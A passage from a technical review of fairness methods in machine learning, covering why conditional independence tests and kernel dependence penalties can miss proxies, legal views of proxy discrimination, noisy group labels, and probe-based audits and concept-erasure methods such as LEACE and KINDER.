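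He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the theorem with an example in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Let Y be a normally distributed label, and let D be the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. Z is D plus random noise, and A is D plus separate random noise. Z ⊥ A | Y holds exactly, because Y determines D and the noise in Z is independent of the noise in A. But Z and A have a correlation of 0.89 when each noise term has variance 1, and Y looks irrelevant to both unless one knows to check the thirtieth decimal place. Z therefore seems to carry a great deal of information about A that Y does not.

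For any conditionally dependent distribution, Shah and Peters construct a conditionally independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it. A test that reports no dependence for the independent distribution will therefore also fail to detect the dependence in the original.

The same construction can hide real dependence. Let A be +1 or −1 at random, and let Z equal A when D is even and −A when D is odd. Anyone who has Z and all thirty decimals of Y can work out A exactly, but any realistic analysis would find Z and A unrelated at every level of Y. Lenders don't record income to thirty decimals, and He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why conditional tests so often fail in practice.

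### Errors in the conditional means

He and colleagues studied KCI, the kernel test based on regression residuals, to find the practical cause. They prove that, given the true conditional means, a simple version of the test would control false alarms at every sample size and detect any fixed dependence with enough data. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from estimating those means.

Suppose Z ⊥ A | Y holds, but both regressions predict 0.1 too little at high Y and 0.1 too much at low Y. The residuals of Z and A are then both 0.1 too high at high Y and 0.1 too low at low Y. Their product averages 0.01 at every Y instead of zero, so the test falsely indicates dependence. More test data makes this worse, because the test's threshold for declaring dependence shrinks like 1/n while the spurious dependence stays the same.

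One experiment by He and colleagues used a label with several coordinates. When the regressions and the dependence involved the same coordinate, the test never missed a real dependence but raised false alarms in 21% of cases, compared with the usual target of 5%. When they involved different coordinates, it missed 8% of real dependences and raised false alarms in 10% of cases.

Regression errors can also hide dependence. If the two regressions err in opposite directions and the product of their errors is −0.01, it would cancel a true covariance of 0.01.

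### A label kernel of the wrong width

A conditional kernel measure also needs a kernel on the label, which determines how close two labels must be for the measure to combine their residuals. CIRCE uses the kernel that best predicts the attribute from the label. He et al., who include CIRCE's first author, argue that this can be a very poor choice, because the attribute may change slowly with the label while the dependence between the attribute and the representation changes quickly.

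In their example, Y is normally distributed with variance 1, and the residuals of Z and A have correlation sin(ωY). The correlation is positive at some labels and negative at others, and averages zero. With a Gaussian label kernel of width ℓ and exact regressions, KCI is proportional to

e^(−ω²) · √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2)) · (e^(2ω²/(ℓ² + 2)) − 1)

For ω = 3, increasing the width from 0.3 to 10 lowers this value by a factor of about 6,000, because a wide kernel mixes labels where the correlation is positive with labels where it is negative. GCM, which averages over all labels, corresponds to an infinite width and gives exactly zero. A kernel that is too narrow also fails, because few pairs of people then have labels close enough to count.

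To find a good width, He and colleagues propose maximising the ratio of the estimate to its standard deviation on separate data. This raised power but could also raise the false alarm rate. That rate stayed controlled at every width with 1,000 examples for the regressions, but with 200 it rose sharply over a range of widths. The selected width tended to fall in that range because the regression errors there looked like a strong signal.

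### Why training is harsher than testing

The data in a statistical test normally arise without any regard to the test. A penalised network produces its own features, and training adjusts them specifically to lower the estimate. Write the average batch estimate as D + b, where D is the true dependence and b is the bias. Training then minimises

L_task + λ(D + b)

b is not the same percentage of D for every set of features, so its effect differs from that of a smaller λ. Between two sets that are equally useful for the task, training favours the one with the lower D + b, even if its true dependence D is higher. Rare failures that a tester could reasonably ignore may therefore become likely outcomes of training.

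One thing limits this risk. Hidden information lowers the task loss only if the final layer can use it, and a linear layer cannot decode narrow stripes. But it can decode other codes that a distance-based measure would miss. Suppose U is a useful score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and g is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The network outputs two features:

Z₁ = U and Z₂ = U + 0.001g

The difference Z₂ − Z₁ determines the group exactly, so T(A, Z) = 1, and a linear layer can recover the group by multiplying this difference by 1,000. In a batch of 32, however, the person with the closest score is typically about 0.016 away, while belonging to the other group changes Z₂ by only 0.002. The nearest neighbour is therefore almost as likely to come from one group as from the other, and T_n averages close to zero. Distance covariance, and HSIC with an ordinary kernel width, would also be very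 small because they rely on the same distances.

Standardising each feature would not help, since Z₁ and Z₂ already have almost the same spread. One would have to decorrelate the features first, which is unreliable when a batch has fewer people than features. Weight decay discourages this code by penalising large weights in the final layer, and gradient descent may never find it. In a real network, g would also be a proxy such as the postcode rather than the group itself.

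Noise becomes a problem again when developers choose between models by their estimates. Suppose a developer trains 50 models, all with a true ξ of 0.04, and measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 people. The lowest of the 50 estimates will be about −0.005 on average, so the chosen model will appear to have no dependence. If all the models share one validation sample, their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

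### Evidence from trained networks

Some of the experiments described earlier bear on this argument, though none was designed to test it. The clearest sign is that Giuliani and Lombardi's networks stayed within their correlation limit on the communities training data but exceeded it on the validation data. The networks had partly fitted the estimate on their training sample instead of removing the dependence.

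Grari and colleagues' results suggest that networks don't exploit the weaknesses of the particular estimator they are trained against. If they did, each should score lowest on its own estimator, but on the crime data the network trained against the neural estimate of HGR scored lower on both estimates. Both penalties applied to a single predicted number, though, which leaves much less room for undetected information than a layer of hundreds of features.

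FairSplit penalises a full layer, yet on the Adult data a non-linear probe still recovered gender almost as well as after ordinary training. Training with the penalty may have moved the information into a form that the HSIC estimate barely registers. The same result would be expected if the penalty had been insensitive to non-linear patterns from the start, because those patterns would have survived even if training had not moved anything.

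## Which proxies remain even when the penalised independence holds?

The lender's features might still reveal the group even if unlimited data and a perfect estimator let it reduce the penalised dependence to exactly zero.

### Independence given the label

A perfect predictor, Z = Y, satisfies Z ⊥ A | Y but reveals the group as accurately as the label does. With the earlier repayment rates of 60% and 40%, the group could be guessed with 60% accuracy. If half of the applicants repay, and group 1 makes up 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who default, the accuracy is 80%, the same as when guessing from the postcode.

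The label also limits this leak. If Z ⊥ A | Y, then Z can reveal A only through Y, so T(A, Z) ≤ T(A, Y), and no model can guess the group better from Z than from the label. The lender can calculate this limit before training. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) reports that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the Adult income data have high incomes. The difference is 0.197, so under exact independence given the label, the balanced accuracy at guessing gender could be at most (1 + 0.197)/2, or about 60%. A non-linear probe reached 78.5% on Adult using FairSplit's features, so they reveal far more about gender than even this weaker criterion allows.

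If the penalty conditions on legitimate variables W instead, the representation can still predict the group up to as well as W does, and each variable added to W can raise that limit. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes "masking", where a company deliberately discriminates by ethnicity but hides it by using postcodes. If the company also gets postcode accepted as a legitimate variable, a conditional penalty will not detect the masking.

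The label may be a product of discrimination. In an admissions example from Xu and colleagues, Y is the historical admission decision, which can depend directly on the applicant's gender. A predictor that exactly copies those decisions satisfies equalized odds. Conditioning on department and qualifications instead of Y would expose the direct effect of gender.

### What independence costs in accuracy

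People accept the leak through the label because marginal independence rules out accurate prediction when the groups differ in Y. Zhao and Gordon prove that any predictor with demographic parity satisfies

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups. The proof is short. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its repayment rate. In the example above, the groups repay at rates of 80% and 20%. If both have acceptance rate r, their error rates are at least |0.8 − r| and |r − 0.2|, which add up to at least 0.6. Since the groups are equally large, accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

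Someone who knew every applicant's group and whether they would repay could reach that limit by accepting half of each group. They would reject three eighths of the people in group 1 who would repay. In group 0, they would accept everyone who would repay and three eighths of those who would default. Both groups would then have an error rate of 30%.

The bound doesn't account for group size, so all the errors can fall on a small group. If group 0 were 10% of applicants, the lender could accept 80% of each group and make no mistakes in group 1. The error rate would be 60% in group 0 but only 6% overall.

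Relaxing the constraint lowers the bound by the size of the remaining acceptance gap. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for features, which replaces the acceptance gap with the largest gap that any rule based on Z could produce. Features that can predict repayment perfectly must therefore allow a gap of at least 0.6, so a rule based on them can guess the group with at least 80% accuracy.

Real data are usually too noisy for the bound to matter much. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult dataset against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from their last hidden layer. The table gives error rates in per cent and the acceptance gap in percentage points.

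| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The errors added up to 27.5 before any debiasing, already above the 19.7 that exact parity would require. Cutting the gap to 3.2 points raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. The last step added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points.

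Conditional independence also has a drawback. Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's theorem that when two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier with equalized odds cannot make equally reliable decisions in both. If the lender accepts 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group, 97% of the accepted applicants in group 1 will repay, but only 69% of those in group 0.

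### When is a remaining proxy legitimate?

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two views of which causal paths from the attribute to the prediction are objectionable. A sceptic objects to every path unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose influence people accept as fair, such as the choice of department in Berkeley admissions. A more benevolent observer objects only to paths through variables that people have singled out as proxies.

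"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" proves that data alone cannot generally show whether a protected attribute has an unacceptable influence on a prediction, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables. Two causal structures can generate the same joint distribution, with unacceptable influence in only one of them. T, HSIC and every other measure in this field depend only on the joint distribution, so they give the same value in both cases.

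Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination through an intervention: a score is free of it if assigning people a different value of the proxy would not change the distribution of scores. This is different from independence. Let P be the postcode and let X be a feature that depends on both group and postcode, such as commuting costs. In a linear model,

X = aA + bP + N

score = uP + vX = (u + vb)P + v(aA + N)

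where N is noise. Choosing u = −vb removes the postcode's total effect, so the score no longer discriminates by postcode. But it still contains vaA, and can therefore still predict the group. A dependence penalty would favour a different u, one that makes the postcode's effect offset vaA. The score could then be independent of the group while still changing with the postcode.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which a variable can reveal the attribute, from proxy use, the variable's influence on the decision. Photographs of faces can reveal skin colour, but not every model trained on them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. A penalty on features reduces proxy capacity, but legal claims of discrimination also require proxy use.

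In EU law, using a proxy that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, which a company generally cannot justify. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as linked to sex in this way. UK courts require exact correspondence, so everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In their classic case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so the people who lost out were men aged 60 to 64. A postcode that matches a protected group 80% of the time would probably fall under indirect discrimination instead, and a lender could argue that it had a good and proportionate reason for using it.

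Weerts and colleagues also discuss Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination, which depends on why the proxy is predictive and so can classify two proxies differently even if they have exactly the same T. Membership of a Huntington's disease support group predicts health costs because it indicates the mutation, so an insurer that used membership would be discriminating by proxy. The vocabulary in a job application might correlate with religion, but if it predicts qualifications only because both reflect education, Prince and Schwarcz would not call its use proxy discrimination.

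Regulators may nevertheless expect companies to look for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not act as proxies that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination.

### Proxies that identify only a few people

The proxy in the swimming-pool case affected only people within a five-year age range. Exact independence excludes proxies that affect so few people, but they barely increase T, so any tolerance above zero can allow them.

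*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a yes-or-no feature that 1% of people have. The protected group is 20% of the population, but in the strongest setting it makes up an estimated 92% of the people with the feature. The feature's correlation with group membership is still only 0.19, which makes T about 0.04. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, finds a similar problem in the Adult data. Being born in the United States has higher mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race than being born in China, India or Vietnam does, although it is a much worse sign of membership.

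Sharma proposes limiting the highest share of group members among people with any one value, or range of values, of a feature. The limit adjusts for group size using the Bayes factor, which is the odds of membership among those people divided by the odds in the whole population. At Sharma's illustrative Bayes factor of 19, the limit for two equal groups is a share of 95%. But the lender's postcode would pass with a Bayes factor of only 4, even though it predicts each applicant's group with 80% accuracy.

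### Several attributes at once

A feature can be independent of each of two protected attributes but not of the two together, like the earlier feature that recorded whether two coin flips matched. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% or 0% in every subgroup. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme disparities between subgroups when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

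Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that adding up a separate distance covariance for each attribute misses such patterns. They instead join all the attributes into one vector and penalise its distance covariance with the predictions. On the COMPAS reoffending data, with sex, ethnicity and age as attributes, differences between subgroup averages made up 34% of the variance in predictions without a penalty and 9% with the strongest one. The penalty's value fell by 97%, which makes the method look more successful than the variance share does.

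They also tested joint distance covariance, which is too strict because it is zero only if the protected attributes are also independent of one another. In COMPAS, age is related to ethnicity, so no change to the predictions could bring this penalty to zero. On validation data, it levelled off at about a quarter of its original value.

With a few categorical attributes, one can treat each combination as a group. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that its penalty left smaller gaps than HSIC on Adult, with four groups defined by sex and race. But ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, far more than a mini-batch of 64 can cover. Kearns and colleagues prove that even checking a finished classifier against a rich collection of subgroups is computationally hard in the worst case, although fast approximate methods worked on crime data with 18 protected attributes. One also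 cannot demand parity for every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

Merging categories causes the same problem within a single attribute. If a lender accepts 50% of the majority, 80% of one minority and 20% of another of the same size, the merged minority category has an acceptance rate of 50%. The penalty on majority versus minority is then zero, but the 60-point gap between the two minorities remains. Lee, Antonio and colleagues found this pattern in COMPAS, where penalising dependence on a split into Caucasian and non-Caucasian brought the two groups' averages closer together but left disparities among the non-Caucasian groups.

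### Wrong or missing attribute labels

Many lenders do not know their applicants' race, and records of other attributes contain mistakes. Purely random mistakes are the easiest to deal with. If each label in two equally sized groups has a 20% chance of being flipped, the probability that someone with features Z is recorded as belonging to group 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the true probability. This probability has 0.36 times the variance of p, so the measured T is 36% of the true T. The measured T is therefore zero only when the true T is zero, so driving it to exactly zero removes the true dependence.

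Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for acceptance gaps in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). If a share α of the people recorded in group 1 belong to group 0, and a share β of those recorded in group 0 belong to group 1, the measured gap is 1 − α − β times the true gap. If the groups are the same size and 20% of the labels in each are flipped, a lender that wants a true gap of at most 5 points must aim for a measured gap of at most 3. With the same correction, a lender can flip group labels deliberately to protect people's privacy and still use them to limit the gap during training.

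Random errors do more damage when one group is small. If the protected group is 10% of applicants and 20% of group labels are flipped, most people recorded as members belong to the other group. The measured gap is then 28% of its true value, and T is 17% of its true value. A smaller T also has less influence on the features during training at the same λ. In tests with randomly flipped labels, *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) found that the fairness violations of existing methods grew with the noise.

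Errors that are related to the features are worse, because they can hide dependence completely. Imagine that the lender uses the postcode as its record of group membership and treats everyone in the north as group 1. This is wrong for 20% of each group. Now consider the following acceptance rates:

| | Lives in the north | Lives in the south | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 62.5% | 100% | 70% |
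| Group 0 | 0% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Everyone in the area | 50% | 50% | |

Acceptance is independent of the recorded attribute, so the penalty is zero, but the true groups' acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points. With two equal groups and a 20% error rate, this is the largest gap possible when the penalty is zero. The network can produce it only if its inputs help to identify the people whose records are wrong. That is plausible when race is imputed. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that imputation errors follow geographic and socioeconomic patterns. A lender's inputs usually describe the same patterns.

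A common shortcut is to guess each person's group and then adjust the predictions so that the guessed groups match. In an example from *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026), the gap between the true groups remained after this adjustment. The paper's own method instead uses each person's probability of belonging to each group.

Estimated probabilities of group membership can also make a strong proxy look weak. US lenders often estimate race from surname and address, and Sharma notes that averages of such estimates move towards the population rate. Suppose only members of group 1 have a certain feature, and the feature is unrelated to postcode within the group. The lender scores northerners as 80% likely to belong to group 1 and southerners as 20% likely. If 80% of the people with the feature live in the north, their average score is 0.8 × 0.8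 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The feature then looks like a weaker proxy than a northern postcode, which scores 80%, even though everyone with the feature belongs to group 1.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) goes further and assumes no records of the protected attribute. Lin and Booth fit a model that sorts people into hidden groups using possible proxies, remove the part of each input that these groups predict linearly, and then penalise the remaining correlation between predictions and estimated groups. The weak point is how they select the proxies. For classification, one option is to choose the proxies whose estimated groups have the most similar average outcomes. Randomly formed groups would also do very well by that standard, but a penalty based on them would not protect anyone.

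A small sample of reliable labels would help, because estimating the error rate of the guessed attribute requires some correct labels. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes work by Bharti, Yi and Sulam that uses this error rate and the model's behaviour in the guessed groups to calculate upper limits on the true violation of equalized odds.

### Penalising the predictions instead of the features

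Predictions are independent of A if the features are, but independent predictions don't guarantee independent features. Suppose Z consists of the postcode and a credit score that is independent of A. If the final layer ignores the postcode, its predictions are independent of A. But if a colleague later fits a new final layer to the same features for a mortgage product, that layer can use the postcode as a proxy for A.

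Several predictions can also reveal the protected attribute together, even if each is independent of it. Suppose each applicant's first score is the result of a fair coin toss, and the second is the same result for group 1 and the opposite for group 0. Each score is independent of the group, so separate penalties on them are zero, but comparing the two identifies everyone's group. A lender that publishes several scores therefore has to penalise them jointly. If the coin toss were replaced by a detail that other companies already held, such as whether an account number is odd or even, the second score alone would reveal the group to them.

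### A new population

Weerts and colleagues note that a variable can be a proxy among one insurer's customers but not in the general population, or the reverse, because marketing and the choice of policies affect who becomes a customer.

The rule that accepted half of each group can violate demographic parity by a wide margin in a new region. It met parity by accepting 62.5% of repayers and no defaulters in group 1, but all repayers and 37.5% of defaulters in group 0. In a region where half of each group repays, it would accept 31% of group 1 and 69% of group 0, a gap of 38 points between equally creditworthy groups.

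Equalized odds still holds after this change. If both groups have the same acceptance rate for repayers and the same acceptance rate for defaulters, those rates stay the same when only the repayment rates change, provided that repayers and defaulters in each group have the same mix of features as before. The overall acceptance gap then disappears once the groups repay equally often.

Neither criterion is safe when the features themselves change. A network can remove group information by subtracting one proxy from another. For example, if A codes the groups as +1 and −1, and two features each equal 0.6A plus noise unrelated to the group, their difference does not depend on A. If the first feature equals only 0.2A plus the same noise in the new region, the difference becomes −0.4A plus noise. When the noise in the difference is normally distributed with variance 1, the difference can be used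 to predict the group with 66% accuracy in the new region, though it carried no information about the group in the old one.

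## How can one check whether a proxy has survived?

A low penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that the features no longer reveal A, because the optimiser has spent the whole of training lowering that number. An audit of the finished features gives better evidence:

1. Freeze the network and compute Z for people whose data played no part in training it.
2. Divide these people into a training part and a test part for the probes. All records of one person belong on the same side, since otherwise a probe can recognise the person instead of the attribute.
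3. Train several kinds of probe to predict A from Z, such as logistic regression, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees.
4. Compare each probe's test accuracy with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, and attach a confidence interval.
5. Estimate the dependence between Z and A with a coefficient that the training loss did not include.

If the penalty conditioned on the label, the probes should also be tested separately among people with the same label.

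Plain accuracy can mislead when one group is small. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where Y records whether the patient has a collapsed lung and A whether the image shows a chest tube. Only 7.4% of the images show a tube, so always guessing "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time. Knowing the diagnosis cannot improve on this, because only 39% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, so "no tube" is still the best guess for them. Yet the diagnosis carries a lot of information about the tube. T is 0.29, and guessing "tube" exactly when the patient has a collapsed lung gives a balanced accuracy of 89%. When groups are unequal, an audit should therefore also report balanced accuracy or AUC.

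Hwa, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the last step in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (2024). They trained a small image network against adversaries that estimate Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. They then checked the features with squared distance correlation, a version of distance covariance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On synthetic images, the squared distance correlation was 0.432 without a constraint, 0.298 with a constraint on the predictions and 0.055 with a constraint on the features.

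A coefficient from outside the training loss is harder for training to exploit, but it cannot replace the probes. The label depends on the attribute in these images, so predictions independent of the attribute could be at most about 64% accurate. The network with constrained features reached 84%, so those features still reveal a good deal about the attribute, which the coefficient of 0.055 does not show. The constraint permits this because it is conditional on the label.

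### New probes after adversarial training

The best-known evidence for auditing with new probes comes from Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. During training, an adversary tried to predict an attribute of the tweet's writer, such as race, from the network's features, and the rest of the network learned to make the adversary fail. The race labels came from a model that used the writer's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect.

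The adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance level in these balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task and attribute | New probe, no adversary in training | New probe, adversary in training | Network trained directly on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
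| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 83.9 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 83.9 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

In the first row, the adversary had an accuracy of 49.0% when the new probe reached 56.0% on the same data. The test used about 10,000 tweets, so the standard error of the probe's accuracy is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55.0% to 57.0%, well above chance. If someone used this probe as an acceptance rule, the two groups' acceptance rates would differ by 12 percentage points. By the earlier bound on accuracy, T(A, Z) must be at least 0.12², or about 0.014.

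The formula assumes that test examples are independent, which is doubtful for gender and age because the 10,000 test tweets come from at most 436 users, an average of at least about 23 tweets each. If the probe's successes on two tweets by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 80% larger. The interval for gender would then run from about 56.8% to 60.2%, which is still above chance.

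New probes trained on 90% of the network's training tweets still recovered the attributes in the other 10%, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the network had not merely memorised how to hide the attributes in those tweets. On 166,000 tweets that adversarial training had not used, accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Rare words may explain part of the leak. Tweets that at least nine of ten probes classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and a network adjusts its representation of a rare word only a few times during training.

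Stronger adversaries helped, but not reliably. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but using ten made sentiment impossible to learn. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment strongly associated in the training data, enlarging the adversary raised leakage from 60.6% to as much as 69.4%. They tested these probes on balanced data, so that a probe could not succeed simply by predicting sentiment.

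### Do kernel and rank penalties fare better?

An adversary has to keep learning as the features change, and it may not learn fast enough. A kernel or rank penalty avoids this problem because its formula is fixed, so whether proxies survive it has to be tested separately.

Shkabrii and colleagues found evidence similar to Elazar and Goldberg's for FairSplit, which adds a kernel penalty to the training loss. They applied it to frozen features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. They trained a small network on these features for each of four tasks, such as detecting smiles, with gender as the protected attribute. Linear probes predicted gender from the Fair Space with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, so an audit that used only linear probes might have passed some of these models. Probes with two hidden layers reached 89% to 97%.

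Other fairness methods have the same problem as FairSplit. On the Adult income data, Shkabrii and colleagues trained the same non-linear probe on features from ordinary training and from eight fairness methods, including penalties based on HSIC and MMD. In all nine cases, the probe recovered gender with a balanced accuracy between 78.5% and 80.6%. Most of the methods greatly reduced the gap in predictions, but none made gender noticeably harder to recover.

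*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a better result with the same dependence measure. The method, Obliviator, edits a trained language model's features in repeated rounds. In each round, a new encoder lowers the HSIC between the features and the attribute while keeping their HSIC with the label and with the original features high. A second step selects functions of the new features that correlate with the task but not with the attribute, and the next round starts from those.

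Akbari and colleagues trained several kinds of non-linear probe and reported the highest accuracy. They used two Twitter tasks from the corpus Elazar and Goldberg had used, with race as the protected attribute, and a set of biographies with profession as the label and gender as the protected attribute. With their method, the best probe's accuracy was close to the majority-class rate on all three tasks, compared with 8 to 14 points above that rate with the best competing method.

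The two sets of results differ partly because the methods stop at different points. Shkabrii and colleagues kept only models with at least 95% of ordinary performance, whereas Akbari and colleagues continued until the probes had almost failed. This also weakens Akbari and colleagues' evidence, because they used the same probes to decide when to stop and to test the result. A different kind of probe, not used to decide when to stop, would be a fairer check. Still, the loss in task performance was often small. When task labels were available, Obliviator reduced performance only slightly on the Twitter tasks, and on the biographies the loss was much smaller with features from a larger language model than with features from BERT.

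No published audit appears to cover features trained with a rank-based penalty on T(A, Z). Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues used probes only on tabular features trained to maximise T(Y, Z | A).

### What does a failed probe prove?

A successful probe proves that the attribute is recoverable, but a failed one proves only that one kind of model, trained with one procedure on one set of examples, did not recover it.

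How well a probe can predict the group from the lender's account-number code depends heavily on the kind of model. Logistic regression fitted to the whole population would give everyone the same probability, because the code averages zero in both groups. But the rule "guess the first group if Z is above 0.5", which is also linear, is right 65% of the time. A probe that can compute |Z| is right 80% of the time.

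A probe needs enough training examples to learn a complicated pattern and enough test examples to confirm a weak one. Distinguishing an accuracy of 51% from 50% with 80% power takes about 20,000 test examples. If accuracy is still rising as one adds training data, the current figure underestimates how much information about the protected attribute the features contain.

A useful control is to run the same probes on features from a network trained without the penalty. If they fail there too, they are probably too weak to be informative. One should choose among probes on validation data and use the test set only once, since the best of many test scores is likely to be too high.

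Some probes are certain to fail even if the features still reveal the protected attribute. He, Li and colleagues point out that after linear erasure, an optimal logistic regression on the data used to fit the eraser always has an AUC of exactly 0.5. They therefore used one set of people to fit the erasers, a second to train the probes and a third to test them.

### Linear, quadratic and prototype erasure

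A mathematical guarantee can cover a whole family of probes at once. The best-known method of this kind is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from the paper *LEACE* (2023). It makes the covariance between the edited features and the attribute exactly zero, which for two groups means that their average features are equal. No linear predictor can then have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as the logistic loss. The edit is

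Z′ = Z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (Z − μ)

where μ is the mean of the features and Σ their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) gives every direction the same variance. P then picks out the single direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale before the subtraction. Among all affine edits that achieve zero covariance, this one changes the features least. It would leave the account-number code untouched, because the groups' averages already agree.

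A method called QLEACE performs quadratic erasure, which extends the guarantee to quadratic functions of the features, so the groups' covariances must match as well as their means. This would remove the account-number code, since Z² reveals the postcode. But the remaining features can still fully reveal the group. Suppose Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one group. In the other, it is 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither guarantee requires any change, even though the value of Z always identifies the group.

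KINDER, by Mogharabin and colleagues, is meant to give a more general guarantee. It converts Z into several hundred random cosine features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel. It then computes summary statistics, called prototypes, for each group and removes the directions in which they differ between groups. First-order prototypes are group averages, second-order ones are covariances, and higher-order ones describe the shape of the distribution.

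| Method | What the guarantee makes equal across groups | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Average features | Spread and shape |
| Quadratic erasure | Averages and covariances | Shape |
| KINDER | The chosen prototypes, after projection | Anything those prototypes do not capture |

The theorem about KINDER's own procedure proves that the prototypes are equal, which implies full independence only if the chosen prototypes determine each group's entire distribution. With first-order prototypes, the procedure amounts to linear erasure among the cosine features. Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space is not enough in general, because a probe can apply another non-linear function to the result.

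A separate theorem does establish full independence, but under an affine model:

Z = M_A W + b_A

Here W is a hidden vector independent of the attribute, and each group has its own matrix M_A and shift b_A. The theorem's projection removes every direction in which the groups' versions of the same W can differ. Even when the model holds, this may leave little. For example, if one group's features are twice as spread out as the other's in every direction, the projection has to remove everything. The theorem also applies to projections of the original features, whereas KINDER projects the cosine features.

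Mogharabin and colleagues measured leakage on tweets, with dialect as the protected attribute. The table shows HSIC and the gaps between groups relative to their values before removal, and the size of the edit relative to that of the features.

| Prototypes used | HSIC | Gap in means | Gap in covariances | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First order | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
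| Up to second order | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Up to third order | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Even the strongest version left 43% of the original HSIC. The first-order version should have made the group means equal, but it reduced their measured gap by only 0.2%. The theorem assumes exact group averages, while the algorithm uses running estimates, which may have pointed it in the wrong direction.

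In a comparison with four other erasure methods, KINDER had the lowest HSIC, at 0.46. The next lowest was 0.56, for a method that repeatedly removes whatever directions a linear probe uses, and the other three were between 0.89 and 1.10. These results support KINDER as an improvement on earlier projections, but they don't show how accurately a new probe could recover dialect, because HSIC has no fixed relation to accuracy.

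### Certificates that cover every classifier

A certificate is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on what any classifier could extract from Z. One way to get it is to restrict the encoder to a finite number of outputs. FARE (2023) does this with a decision tree that sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so a later classifier can only choose which cells to accept.

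Let p_j and q_j be the shares of the two groups that fall in cell j. The largest acceptance gap that any classifier can produce is

g = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

and for equal groups the best accuracy at guessing A is again (1 + g)/2. Since p_j and q_j are simple proportions, one can estimate them from a sample and bound the error. With k cells and n new people from each group, standard concentration inequalities give, with 95% confidence,

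g ≤ ĝ + √(k/n) + 2√(ln 40 / (2n))

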